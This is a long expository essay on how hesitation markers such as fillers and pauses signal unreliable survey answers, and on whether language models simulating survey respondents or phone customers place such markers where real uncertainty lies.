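When people answer questions about their own lives and opinions, researchers often have no correct answers to check theirs against. In *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions* (2012), Schober, Conrad and colleagues instead checked whether people stuck to their answers. They counted an answer as unreliable if the respondent changed it before the next question. After the interview, they also gave respondents a paper questionnaire that repeated most of the questions with definitions added, and looked for changed answers.

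The 42 respondents were Dutch university students with an average age of 22. Eight professional interviewers asked them 18 questions about their studies, jobs and clubs, and about asylum seekers and illegal immigration. Half the interviews took place by telephone and half face to face. In each half, some interviewers used a standardised method and could only repeat the question or say something like "Whatever it means to you". Others used a conversational method and could explain a term if the respondent asked or seemed to need help.

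Schober and colleagues called an answer disfluent if it contained a filler, an audible pause, a self-repair or a restart. Fillers made up 79% of these disfluencies, and hedges did not count. Overall, respondents changed 9.8% of disfluent answers and 2.1% of fluent ones before the next question. On the later questionnaire, they changed 32.1% of disfluent answers and 21.9% of fluent ones, leaving aside answers that followed an explanation in conversational interviews. The results varied a good deal between the four groups:

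| Type of interview | Changed before next question: fluent | Changed before next question: disfluent | Changed on later questionnaire: fluent | Changed on later questionnaire: disfluent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone, standardised | 1.1% | 1.6% | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Telephone, conversational | 4.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Face to face, standardised | 0.0% | 6.7% | 14.8% | 34.4% |
| Face to face, conversational | 3.3% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 31.5% |

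Each row represents no more than 11 people, so the percentages are rough, but disfluent answers were less reliable in every comparison. The difference was smallest for standardised telephone interviews (top row), where only 1.6% of disfluent answers changed before the next question. These interviews are also the closest of the four to a traditional opinion poll.

Most unreliable answers come with a disfluency, but a disfluency is weak evidence that an answer is unreliable. Schober and colleagues report on 315 exchanges in the face-to-face interviews, 19 of which produced an unreliable answer. Respondents were disfluent in 16 of those 19, but also in 95 exchanges where the answer was reliable, so about six in seven disfluent answers were reliable.

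Combining sound and vision also helps identify unreliable answers. When respondents spoke disfluently and looked away, 9 of 36 answers were unreliable, compared with 7 of 75 when they only spoke disfluently and 2 of 191 when they did neither. However, looking away did not predict changes on the later questionnaire.

Respondents said "uh" or "um" 12.2 times per 100 words on the telephone and 6.4 times face to face. Schober and colleagues suggest that people who can be seen also show difficulty with their faces and eyes, and so rely less on their voices. Yet disfluency predicted changes in answers during the interview better face to face than on the telephone.

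The rate of fillers also depended on the kind of question. Respondents used 5.7 fillers per 100 words when answering simple questions, such as whether somebody was a full-time student, and 19.1 when answering a question that required them to remember several things and count them. A simulated respondent could therefore match the average rate and still put most of its fillers in the wrong answers.

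### Does it matter whether the interviewer can help?

Schober and colleagues conclude that disfluencies are more frequent and more diagnostic when interviewers can clarify questions. If so, people may show their difficulty more openly to a listener who can help, whether or not they mean to ask for help.

Respondents were disfluent at least once in 55.4% of conversational exchanges and 43.8% of standardised ones. This difference could be due to the length of the exchanges, since conversational ones lasted 28.2 seconds on average, against 16.4 for standardised ones, and so gave respondents more opportunity to be disfluent. Respondents used 8.7 fillers per 100 words in conversational interviews and 10.0 in standardised ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

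It is also uncertain whether disfluencies were more diagnostic in conversational interviews than in standardised ones. In conversational interviews, respondents changed 15.4% of disfluent answers and 3.6% of fluent ones before the next question, compared with 4.1% and 0.6% in standardised interviews. The gap is larger in conversational interviews (11.8 percentage points against 3.5), but the ratio is larger in standardised ones (about seven to one against about four to one). The difference between the gaps fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Schober and Bloom's earlier study adds to the doubt, because some combinations of cues predicted a need for clarification only in standardised interviews.

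The interviewer's help may have produced some of the changes. A respondent might hesitate, hear the interviewer explain what counts as a job, and then correct her answer. In a standardised interview, she could hesitate just as much but have no new information to make her change it. Her "um" would be equally good evidence of doubt, but her first answer would count as reliable unless she changed it on the later questionnaire.

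Respondents' later answers support this explanation. When conversational interviewers had clarified a question after a disfluent answer, respondents changed none of those answers on the later questionnaire, compared with 30.3% of disfluent answers in standardised interviews. The result for clarified answers comes from only eight people, but it is consistent with the idea that the interviewers had already resolved the problem.

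Researchers who simulate interviews also need to simulate the interviewer. If a simulated respondent answers "um, I suppose so" on a fixed questionnaire, the researcher sees a hint of doubt but cannot find out what caused it. A simulated interviewer could follow up, but this would help only if the hesitation came from a difficulty that an explanation could remove. If the "um" had been added for realism, the interviewer would look for a problem that did not exist.

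### Slow answers and spoken doubts

Schober and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Draisma and Dijkstra among the evidence that delays and disfluencies accompany problematic answers in telephone interviews. Respondents can also put their doubts into words, as in "I never thought about that before" or "I have no idea". Such remarks are easier to interpret than an "um" because the respondent states the problem. But they are rarer, which is one reason Schober and colleagues studied disfluencies.

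Very quick answers, like very slow ones, can be a sign that a respondent needs clarification. Conrad and Schober describe a 2005 study by Patrick Ehlen in which respondents believed they were talking to a computer, while a researcher was playing them recorded speech. The time before they spoke predicted whether they needed clarification better than any other cue in their speech. Both very quick and very slow respondents benefited more from an explanation than those in between. The slow ones were presumably struggling, and the quick ones may have been too confident to notice that they had misunderstood. Ehlen also adjusted the limits for quick and slow answers by respondents' age, since a pause that is long for a younger person may be normal for an older one.

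### "Don't know" and opinions that people do not hold

A respondent who says "don't know" gives information that a forced choice between "support" and "oppose" would hide. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many opinions recorded in surveys are not really held. He found that many people interviewed several times over a few years switched sides on the same political questions, with no clear trend. He suggested that on some issues part of the public had stable opinions and the rest answered as if at random, and he called the latter group's answers non-attitudes.

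A poll can mislead when people who have no opinion answer anyway. Suppose that 40% of people firmly support a policy, 20% firmly oppose it and 40% have no opinion but choose an answer at random when asked. Half of the last group will say "support", so the poll will show 60% support. A silicon sample that also gives 60% would match the poll, even though only 40% of people firmly support the policy.

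A second interview would reveal the problem. If *h* is the share of people who hold a stable opinion, and the rest choose at random each time, then the share who give a different answer the second time is

(1 − *h*) / 2.

In this example *h* is 0.6, so 20% of people would change sides, although total support would stay at about 60%. A simulation would have to reproduce both the total and this instability, and assign the unstable answers to the right people.

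However, changed answers do not prove that people had no opinion. Conrad and Schober report that people interpret the terms in attitude questions at least as variably as those in factual ones. Someone might agree that asylum seekers come because they are in danger, then disagree after reading a broader definition of "asylum seeker". Her opinion about the people she first had in mind may not have changed. Interviewers cannot always solve this by explaining the term, because the explanation might influence the attitude they want to measure.

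"Don't know" can also mean several things. In the quiz experiments it usually meant that the speaker had little idea, but a slow "don't know" more often came from someone who felt close to the answer. In an opinion survey, the person could have never considered the issue, see both sides, or prefer not to say. A quick "no idea" and a long "um, I don't know, really" suggest different follow-up questions, but the difference is lost when both are recorded as "don't know".

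### When people type their answers

People who type their answers can be as unsure as people who speak, and they can misunderstand the same questions. But many surveys, and most chats with AI systems, are typed and may have no fillers to lose, which is a good reason not to add "um" to every simulated answer.

Conrad and Schober tested this with the furniture question and others like it. Respondents read the questions on a screen and could click on a term to see its definition. They clicked in 83% of the complicated cases when told to use the definitions to make sure they understood, but in 23% when told only that definitions were available. The lower figure was about half the rate at which telephone respondents had asked for help. Clicking takes little effort and avoids the embarrassment of asking, so the low rate suggests most people did not realise they needed a definition.

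A telephone interviewer might have heard some of these people hesitate. Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) criticise the usual design of web surveys for assuming that respondents understand a question once it appears on the page. Typed answers from real people therefore already lack some of the information an interview could have provided. A simulated respondent can match those answers exactly without showing researchers what people thought the question meant.

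Typed answers do leave other traces, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Typed trace | What it may show | What else could cause it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow answer | Trouble understanding or deciding | Slow reading or an interruption | Fairly good, from web surveys as well as speech |
| Click on a definition | Doubt about a term | Curiosity | Good when people click, but many who need help do not |
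| Changed answer | Weak commitment or a corrected misunderstanding | A slip of the mouse | Mostly indirect, from spoken interviews |
| Written hedge | Doubt about the content | Politeness or habit | Weak as a sign of a wrong answer |
| Skipped question | No opinion or a wish not to answer | Tiredness or oversight | Weak without a follow-up question |

Response time is the most promising of these because a web survey can record it for every question without asking respondents to do anything extra. Schober and colleagues cite studies in which it was evidence of how much trouble people had with a question. Researchers still need to compare it with the person's usual speed and the length of the question. A simulated respondent's computing time is no substitute, because it depends on the hardware and the length of the output as well as the question.

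Written hedges seem to be the closest match to spoken ones, but respondents can only write them if the survey accepts free text. A respondent can write "probably, if it isn't too expensive" in a text box but can only tick "yes" on a form. Even in speech, the case for treating hedges as evidence of uncertainty is weaker than the case for hesitation. Conrad and Schober list fillers, restarts, long pauses and descriptions of circumstances as the cues from Schober and Bloom's interviews, but not hedges.

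Typing also lets people correct an answer before anyone sees it. If someone using a chat service types "Tuesday", deletes it and sends "Wednesday", the recipient sees only "Wednesday". If they send "Tuesday" and then "sorry, Wednesday", the transcript keeps both. Researchers who want to know how often chat users change their minds therefore need to record keystrokes as well as messages, with the respondents' permission.

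## Theory: what a model given a profile can know about a person

In May 1987, a teacher told an American interviewer that the government should spend more on services because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher answered the same question by calling for cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that the teacher had not necessarily changed their mind. They propose that most people have no ready-made answer to a typical survey question and form one when asked.

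Such switches are common. Interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services twice in 1980, six months apart, and only about half gave the same answer both times. Converse attributed such switches to non-attitudes, while his critics thought that people had stable opinions which vague questions measured badly. Zaller and Feldman think instead that people have too many opinions. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and they assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, although recent thoughts are more likely to. People then answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind, which may be several or only one.

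In one of their examples, 80% of a woman's considerations favor one answer and 20% favor the other. If she answers based on the first one that comes to mind, she will give her usual answer in 80% of interviews, and her answers in any two interviews will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though her outlook hasn't changed.

### Where hesitation could come from

Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests where fillers and pauses might arise, though it does not model them. They cite the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski, who divide answering into four steps: people decide what the question is about, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine these into a view and fit the view to the options on offer. A respondent could get stuck at any step. Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 people at length about equality and found that, when free to talk, they would "shade, modulate,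 deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration".

Hesitation at the combining step could be informative, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the woman above thinks of three considerations, drawn independently, and goes with the majority. In 48% of interviews she will have thoughts on both sides, and she will then give her unusual answer 20% of the time. When all three thoughts agree, she will do so only 1.5% of the time. If mixed thoughts make her say "um", the "um" is a good warning that her answer may not be her usual one. A very good profile might record the 80:20 split in her considerations, but it could not record which three she will think of in a future interview.

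The evidence for this part of the theory is mixed. In the 1987 study, interviewers asked people what came to mind about three issues, and coders noted remarks such as "That's a tough question". Among respondents who had to discuss the issue before answering, 28–37% made at least one such remark, depending on the issue. In the other half of the study, people explained their answers afterwards. Those whose considerations all pointed the same way in both interviews gave the same answer twice in 87–96% of cases. People with evenly divided considerations did so in 50–59% of cases, but there were at most 11 of them on any issue.

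However, conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether an answer would change. The teacher, for example, expressed no doubt on either occasion. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once people start thinking about a crisis in education, they do not think about bloated government. If so, related considerations come to mind together, and the calculation above overstates how much could be learned from a hesitation. The theory also predicts that making people think harder will make their answers more stable, which did not happen. Zaller later acknowledged that his model of opinion overlooks some less conventional attitudes.

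Only part of a person's answer depends on the moment it is given. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used data from people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question to get each person's deviation from it. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable, and a profile could in principle capture that part. The other 39% changed between occasions. Doubt may also divide into lasting doubts that a profile could record and passing ones that it could not, but Ahn and colleagues studied answers, not hesitation.

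### Why a simulated "um" adds nothing to the profile

Information theory gives an exact version of this point. Let *U* be a real person's uncertainty when she answers, *P* her profile, *Q* the question and *M* the marker (or lack of one) in the answer a model simulates for her. The argument applies a standard result whose definitions are in any textbook account, such as the one in *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026).

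Entropy, written *H*, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about something. If its possible values have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ log₂(1/*p*ₙ).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a 10% chance has an entropy of about 0.47. Conditional mutual information is the average drop in entropy when the observer learns one more thing. For somebody who already has the profile and the question, the marker is worth

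I(*U*; *M* | *P*, *Q*) = *H*(*U* | *P*, *Q*) − *H*(*U* | *M*, *P*, *Q*).

The argument then takes four steps.

1. A simulator works only from its inputs. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, defines a digital twin as a function of a person's recorded characteristics, the condition she is in and a random draw. Applied to markers, this gives *M* = *f*(*P*, *Q*, *E*), where *E* is the random draw.
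2. Fix the profile and the question. Only *E* can now make the difference between an answer with "um" and one without.
3. *E* comes from a random-number generator that has no connection with the person. The simulated "um" is therefore exactly as likely if she is sure as if she is unsure.
4. This makes *U* and *M* independent once *P* and *Q* are fixed, and as Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, put it in their definition of the problem, conditional independence means that the conditional mutual information is zero. So I(*U*; *M* | *P*, *Q*) = 0.

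The second step of the argument fails for the real woman's "um", which can also depend on what is going on in her mind. The argument still applies to a more capable language model, because better training changes the function *f* but not its inputs.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are unreliable. Human speakers produce a marker in 60% of the unreliable answers and 30% of the rest, which comes to 330 markers, or 33% of all answers. A simulator produces markers at the same overall rate but places them at random. Suppose that each simulated answer stands for one of the human ones:

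| | Human markers | Simulated markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable answers with a marker | 60 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Reliable answers with a marker | 270 of 900 | 297 of 900 |
| Chance that a marked answer is unreliable | 60/330 ≈ 18% | 33/330 = 10% |
| Chance that an unmarked answer is unreliable | 40/670 ≈ 6% | 67/670 = 10% |

A researcher should raise her estimate that an answer is unreliable from 10% to about 18% if she hears a human marker, and lower it to about 6% if she doesn't. With the simulator, her estimate should stay at 10% whether or not there is a marker. If she could go back to 330 people, she would find 60 of the 100 unreliable answers by following the human markers. She would find about 33 by following the simulated ones, the same as by choosing people at random.

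Human markers are still a modest clue here, removing about 0.025 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty, or roughly 5%. Disfluency was a somewhat stronger sign in Schober and colleagues' small face-to-face sample.

### What the argument does not rule out

The result that a marker adds no information applies to someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from the profile and the question, which no researcher has done. A marker can still be useful, just as a calculator is useful although its output adds no information to its inputs. For example, if a simulated respondent hesitates over a question about pension law because its profile describes a 19-year-old, the hesitation may alert the researcher to a problem they had missed.

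A model may well be able to predict which questions confuse people in general. Suppose that 18% of answers to one question and 2% of answers to another are unreliable, and that the simulator always says "um" when answering the harder question and never when answering the easier one. With equal numbers of answers to each, the chance that an answer is unreliable is 10% overall and 18% when it contains an "um", the same as for the human speakers above. The marker would be valuable for testing a questionnaire, but it would not help identify the confused respondents, because everyone who answered the harder question would have the same "um".

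A shuffling test can separate the two abilities. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the digital twins' predictions for each participant to someone else in the same study, the share of variation in personal deviations that the predictions explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The little that the twins had captured was therefore specific to individuals. Researchers could similarly swap simulated markers among people who had answered the same question. If the markers then predict unreliable answers less well, some of their value comes from the profiles; if they predict just as well, it comes from the questions.

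Profiles based on recorded interviews are a harder case, since the transcript may contain the person's real markers. Somebody who said "um, I suppose" whenever the interviewer mentioned taxes may well be unsure about a new tax question. The argument still holds because the markers from the interview are now part of *P*, but *P* can then contain much more about a person's doubts than a list of demographic facts does.

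To test whether a model uses a person's hesitation, researchers could make two profiles from each interview, one verbatim and one with the markers of hesitation (fillers, self-repairs and hedges) removed, and have the model answer new questions from each. The people interviewed would then answer the same questions twice. If the markers in the model's answers predict which answers people change better when the model has the verbatim profile, it has used the person's real hesitation. A third profile, with markers from somebody else's interview, would show whether any disfluent transcript has the same effect. The new questions would have to differ from those in the interview, or the model could copy the hesitation from the old answers.

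### Answers that follow the profile too closely

If an answer depends partly on passing thoughts, people with the same profile should often disagree. Simulated respondents disagree much less. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a profile of each from 31 facts. These were the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 answers about their values. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 questions about politics, trust, religion and other matters from each profile, and Suchecki and Florès compared the results with what the person had said:

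| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation that the profile explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variation that it leaves unexplained | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The first two rows use the total variation in human answers as their unit. Suchecki and Florès call the pattern over-determination, meaning that the profile determines the simulated answer far more strongly than it determines the real one. The models' answers were closer than real people's to what someone with that profile would typically say, but they predicted the particular person's answers poorly. A simple statistical model fitted to human answers, using the same 31 facts, reached a correlation of 0.44 with the matched person's answers.

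This seems to happen partly because the models rely on whichever fact in the profile sounds most like the question. Concern for nature made up 62% of the profile's influence on GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. In people's own answers it made up 25%, and their country mattered more.

Some of the unexplained human variation must be measurement error, such as careless answers. Suchecki and Florès calculate that error alone could account for the gap only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer, which is hard to believe. They used one prompt format and two fairly small models, but the problem also appears in other setups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which covers three American surveys, party identification explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much variation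 in simulated answers as in human ones. The highest ratio came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models tested.

Adding randomness makes a model's answers vary more, but the added variation doesn't reflect differences between people. When GPT-5-mini answered from the same 1,000 profiles three times, its answers varied, but this variation was only 12% of the variation among people that the profiles left unexplained. The *Latent-Predisposition Personas* experiments tried more randomness on a model called Qwen, along with richer backstories and instructions to be less stereotyped. The simulated respondents then contradicted themselves too often, with a test–retest reliability of only 33–59% of the human level. In the information argument, these remedies increase *E*, which has nothing to do with the person. A developer who increases randomness to get more natural hesitation will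 have the same problem.

Suchecki and Florès also tested how GPT-5-mini answers with less information by removing, for each question, the three facts that had most influenced its answers. On average, the answers became more uniform, with the share choosing the most popular option rising from 45% to 55%. Nothing in the answers indicated that important information was missing. However, the prompt required the model to return only one of the listed options, so it could not answer "I'm not sure". The result therefore does not establish that the model would have sounded confident in free conversation.

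### When the treatment changes the person

A profile leaves most of a person unspecified, and a language model fills the gaps using everything else in its prompt. This is a problem in simulated experiments, where researchers give the same profile two different treatments and compare the answers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old man who tries two AI health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To make each conversation coherent, the model may turn the man into a serious athlete with the first coach and someone who rarely exercises with the second.

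Suppose that the two coaches are equally good, and that athletes give either coach 6 out of 10 while everyone else gives either coach 8. If the model simulates 80% of the men who meet the technical coach as athletes, but only 20% of those who meet the general coach, the average scores will be 6.4 and 7.6. The general coach appears better by 1.2 points, but the whole difference comes from who is giving the scores. A real experiment avoids this because the coach cannot change a man's athletic past. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, *L* is the profile, *X* is all the person's traits and *A* is the treatment. In a randomised trial, traits follow P(*X* | *L*) in both groups, whereas in the simulation they follow P(*X* | *A*, *L*), which can differ between treatments. The observed difference is then the true effect plus a bias that can be positive or negative.

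Lin and colleagues looked for such changes by asking simulated people, after the treatment, about things it could not have altered. In one experiment, respondents with a specified age and sex read a statement for or against making border security a priority. In two others, an assistant praised or criticised a book or a film. The simulated people then answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics, and in the book and film experiments they also said whether they had already heard of the title. For most of the models, the answers differed between treatments. Differences in political views are weaker evidence than differences in race or citizenship, since an argument about immigration might sway a real person's politics a little. In the film experiment, two of the smallest models showed hardly any change, perhaps because they were worse at inferring what kind of person would be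 having the conversation.

Adding detail to the profile helped only if it was the right detail. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people for further traits and then fixed the same traits under both treatments. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the two treatment groups less alike for several models. Adding religion and questions closely related to immigration made them more alike again. The results for books and films were less consistent, and one model barely improved.

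The same problem could affect a researcher who uses simulated respondents to find out which of two wordings makes people hesitate more. A question about "fiscal consolidation" may lead the model to portray somebody familiar with economics, while "spending cuts" leads it to portray somebody who is not. The technical wording could then produce fewer "um"s in the simulation, although it would confuse more of the real respondents.

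## Transcripts compared: the markers that models leave out, add or misplace

Language models that play telephone customers use almost no fillers unless instructed to. *Prompts versus Rules*, an audit of simulators built for spoken conversation, measured this at 299 points in conversations between a simulated customer and a commercial voice agent. At each point, three models wrote the customer's next reply, given the same role and conversation so far. With no instruction about disfluency, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview used no fillers, and GPT-5 used about one per 1,800 words.

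The researchers then told the models that they were speaking on a phone call and should include "um", "uh", repeated words, false starts and pauses. They asked for these occasionally, in roughly half of sentences, or in most sentences:

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fillers per 1,000 words, "occasionally" | 19 | 25 | 37 |
| Fillers per 1,000 words, "roughly half" | 33 | 75 | 64 |
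| Fillers per 1,000 words, "most sentences" | 35 | 74 | 75 |
| Repetitions per 1,000 words, "most sentences" | 3 | 6 | 33 |
| Share of fillers on the first word of the turn, "most sentences" | 63% | 38% | 60% |
| Turns with any filler or repetition, "most sentences" | 29% | 81% | 94% |

These rates are within the human range. The median speaker in Clark and Fox Tree's British recordings used 17.3 fillers per 1,000 words, and all three models exceeded that figure when asked to hesitate only "occasionally". But the instructions gave little control over how often the models hesitated. Asking for disfluency in most sentences instead of half barely changed the filler rate of two models, and GPT-4o mini still produced no filler or repetition in 71% of its turns. The same wording also produced about twice as many fillers in one model as in another, so a researcher who switches models may unintentionally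 change how hesitant the customers sound.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini put most of their fillers at the first word, as in "Um, are you sure about that?" GPT-5 spread them more widely. People hesitate at the start of a sentence, but also in the middle, before a name or figure they are trying to recall. The audit did not compare the models with human callers, so it can't show how far either pattern is from real speech.

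The prompt asked for false starts, but none of the models produced the longer kind of self-repair, in which a speaker abandons one version and begins another, as in "for Monday, no, Tuesday". A test that relies on these simulated customers would not show whether the agent books the right day after a correction like this, and its transcripts would contain no abandoned first versions for a researcher to learn from.

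### Inserting markers by rule

The researchers behind the audit all worked for Dialpad, a company that builds voice agents, and they propose their own alternative to prompting. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes the customer's reply without disfluencies.
2. A program goes through the gaps between words, skipping any next to a number, an email address or something similar.
3. At each remaining gap, it inserts a disfluency with a probability of 0.2 multiplied by a setting between 0 and 1.
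4. Half of the insertions are "um" or "uh", 30% repeat the start of the next word ("I- I need") and the rest are pauses.
5. A speech program reads the result aloud.

At a setting of 0.5, the chance of an insertion is 0.1 per gap, and half of that is for fillers, so the expected rate is about 50 fillers per 1,000 words. The measured rate was 47. The filler rate rose from 28 to 84 across the four settings tested, and at most 16% of the fillers fell on the first word of a turn. Developers can therefore reliably test an agent with slightly hesitant customers and then with very hesitant ones.

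*Prompts versus Rules* warns that control is not the same as realism. In one conversation, an agent quotes a fee of 1%, and the customer replies, "I thought the fee was 2.5%. Are you sure about that?" At a setting of 0.75, the second sentence becomes "Are you sure uh, about that?" A real customer might well have hesitated before "2.5%", like the man in the British recordings who had to search for "one fifty an hour", but the rule forbids this. The ban is sensible because a filler inside a phone number could make the agent mishear it and confuse the test results. But it also keeps hesitation away from the figures a customer is most likely to be unsure of.

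The program also seeds its random-number generator with the text of the reply, so the same reply always gets the same markers and developers can repeat a test exactly. If one simulated customer has the contract in front of her and another is guessing, but both reply "I thought the fee was 2.5%", they will hesitate in the same places. By the information argument, these markers add no information about a customer's doubt beyond what is already in the words.

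### Building markers into the simulator

Other developers have tried to make the placement of markers more human. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), in *SpokenUS*, added markers to existing dialogues between customers and service agents, turned the dialogues into speech and trained a model on them to play the customer. They first chose which utterances would be disfluent, using a formula that Shriberg had fitted to human speech. For an utterance of *L* words,

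P(disfluent) = 1 − 0.9453^*L*.

This gives 43% for an utterance of 10 words and 68% for one of 20. But the constant comes from calls to human travel agents, and SpokenUS simulates people talking to a machine. With Shriberg's rate for people talking to a computer (0.8 disfluencies per 100 words), the figure for 10 words would be about 8% instead of 43%. That old rate may not fit today's callers either.

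Lee and colleagues then gave each disfluent utterance one of six types, including fillers, repetitions, restarts and corrections, all with equal probability. So only a sixth of the added disfluencies are fillers, compared with 79% in the Dutch interviews that Schober and colleagues analysed. Corrections always replace a detail such as a day or a name. For the other types, the program places the disfluency within two words of such a detail half of the time and anywhere in the utterance the other half. This follows research showing that people hesitate more when they have to retrieve precise information. The rule is nearly the opposite of Dialpad's and more plausible for human speech. But it is based on how hard a kind of word usually is to produce, so a simulated customer who knows her phone number by heart will stumble over it as often as one who has just changed it.

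In a third approach, a language model rewrites typed dialogue in a spoken style. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXGEN*, compared the result with the Switchboard telephone calls. Fillers made up 3.5% of the simulated users' words and 3.9% of the real callers' words, but repetitions were only about a third as common as in real calls. Rewriting can also change what the speaker said. In one example, somebody says that they use a tool to explain insurance terms and "also" to help write correspondence. In the spoken version, they use it "mostly" for the first purpose and "sometimes" for the second, although the original didn't indicate how often they did either.

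| Method | Where markers go | Comparison with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Wherever the model puts them, often on the first word | None in the Dialpad audit |
| Dialpad's rule | Random gaps, but not next to numbers | None |
| SpokenUS | Longer utterances more often, and half of most types near details | Length formula from human calls; listeners' ratings |
| DuplexGen | Wherever the rewriting model puts them | Overall rates of fillers and repetitions |

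None of these comparisons tests whether markers appear when the speaker is unsure. Listeners' ratings are an especially poor guide to this. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how authentic the user's spoken behaviour was. The simulator SpokenUS scored 4.11, and recordings of real people scored 3.80. A simulator cannot be more like a person than people are, so the raters may have been rewarding speech that matched their idea of a hesitant customer. The sample was also small, with 20 conversations for each system.

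Randomly placed markers can still be useful for testing whether a voice agent handles untidy speech, because the test doesn't depend on whether the customer was in doubt. Lee and colleagues scored an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini out of 100 for how well it recorded customers' details. With SpokenUS simulating the customer, the agent scored 73.8 when it received the words as text and 49.5 when it relied on speech recognition. With a more fluent simulator, the same change lowered its score by only 3.7 points. Agents often accepted a misheard detail without asking for confirmation, especially when it was next to a disfluency. SpokenUS also interrupts, expresses emotion and splits long numbers across turns, so disfluency accounts for only part of the drop.

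### Listening and disagreeing

Listeners also use small words to show how they are taking what the other person says. "Uh-huh" usually means that the listener is following, and "oh" that they have just learned or realised something. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, tested how models use these words by having the models recreate Switchboard calls. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models played pairs of strangers with the same topic, gender, age and education as real pairs. The researchers collected 200 conversations for each of six combinations of model and prompt, and most of the prompts asked for "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh".

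The models used these words at different rates from people and often in the wrong places. That could mislead someone testing a product, because an "oh" from a simulated customer suggests that the agent has told her something new. The simulated speakers also echoed each other's words, sentence structures and ideas more than real callers did, and increasingly so as the conversation went on. Their greetings and goodbyes differed too. In a second study, people read excerpts and judged whether each came from humans or a model, and the simulated conversations did not consistently pass as human.

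These models are now well behind the best available. Bietti, quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), expects better models to narrow the gap but thinks key differences will probably remain. Newer systems can still simulate listeners badly. The Dialpad researchers also examined τ-Voice, a spoken version of the τ-bench tests in which a language model decides when the simulated customer should speak. Over 346 turns by the agent, the customer interrupted 219 times and gave a brief sign of listening, such as "mm-hmm", only 13 times. These results must be partly due to the model's instructions to stay silent when in doubt.

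Simulated groups also disagree less than people do. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), eight models held chatroom conversations in which each participant had a social role, such as a profession. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people, and their tone was more positive. The human chats were typed conversations between pairs of paid workers, so they are an imperfect comparison for groups, but some of the models had debate topics, which should have produced more disagreement. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less consistently positive than the rest.

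Immediate agreement in a simulated group affects markers as well as opinions. In the telephone calls that Kendrick and Torreira studied, the slowest replies were half-hearted acceptances. A simulated group whose members agree at once has none of these, and adding "um" to its transcripts will not create any. Bian and colleagues found more words such as "think" and "know" in the simulated chats, but that count doesn't settle how much the models hedge, because "think" is a hedge in "I think it's too expensive" but not in "think about the cost".

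### Written answers and interviews

People rarely type "um" into a survey, so for written answers the more useful comparison is between what people and models choose to mention. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed workers on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two sites that pay people for small tasks, about drones and privacy. They suspected a respondent of using AI if the person admitted it, copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted something into every open-ended answer. One question asked how drone operators should handle people's data:

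| | Suspected AI answers | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Average similarity in meaning within the group | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Share asking for data to be deleted | 11.1% | 29.6% |

The suspected AI answers covered more ground but resembled each other more in wording and meaning. Researchers do not necessarily learn more about a respondent from a longer list. Somebody who writes only that operators should delete the data has shown what matters most to her, but a researcher reading a list of four safeguards has to guess which one the respondent would insist on. The survey also asked whom respondents would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Those other respondents most often chose somebody they knew, such as a relative who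 had died.

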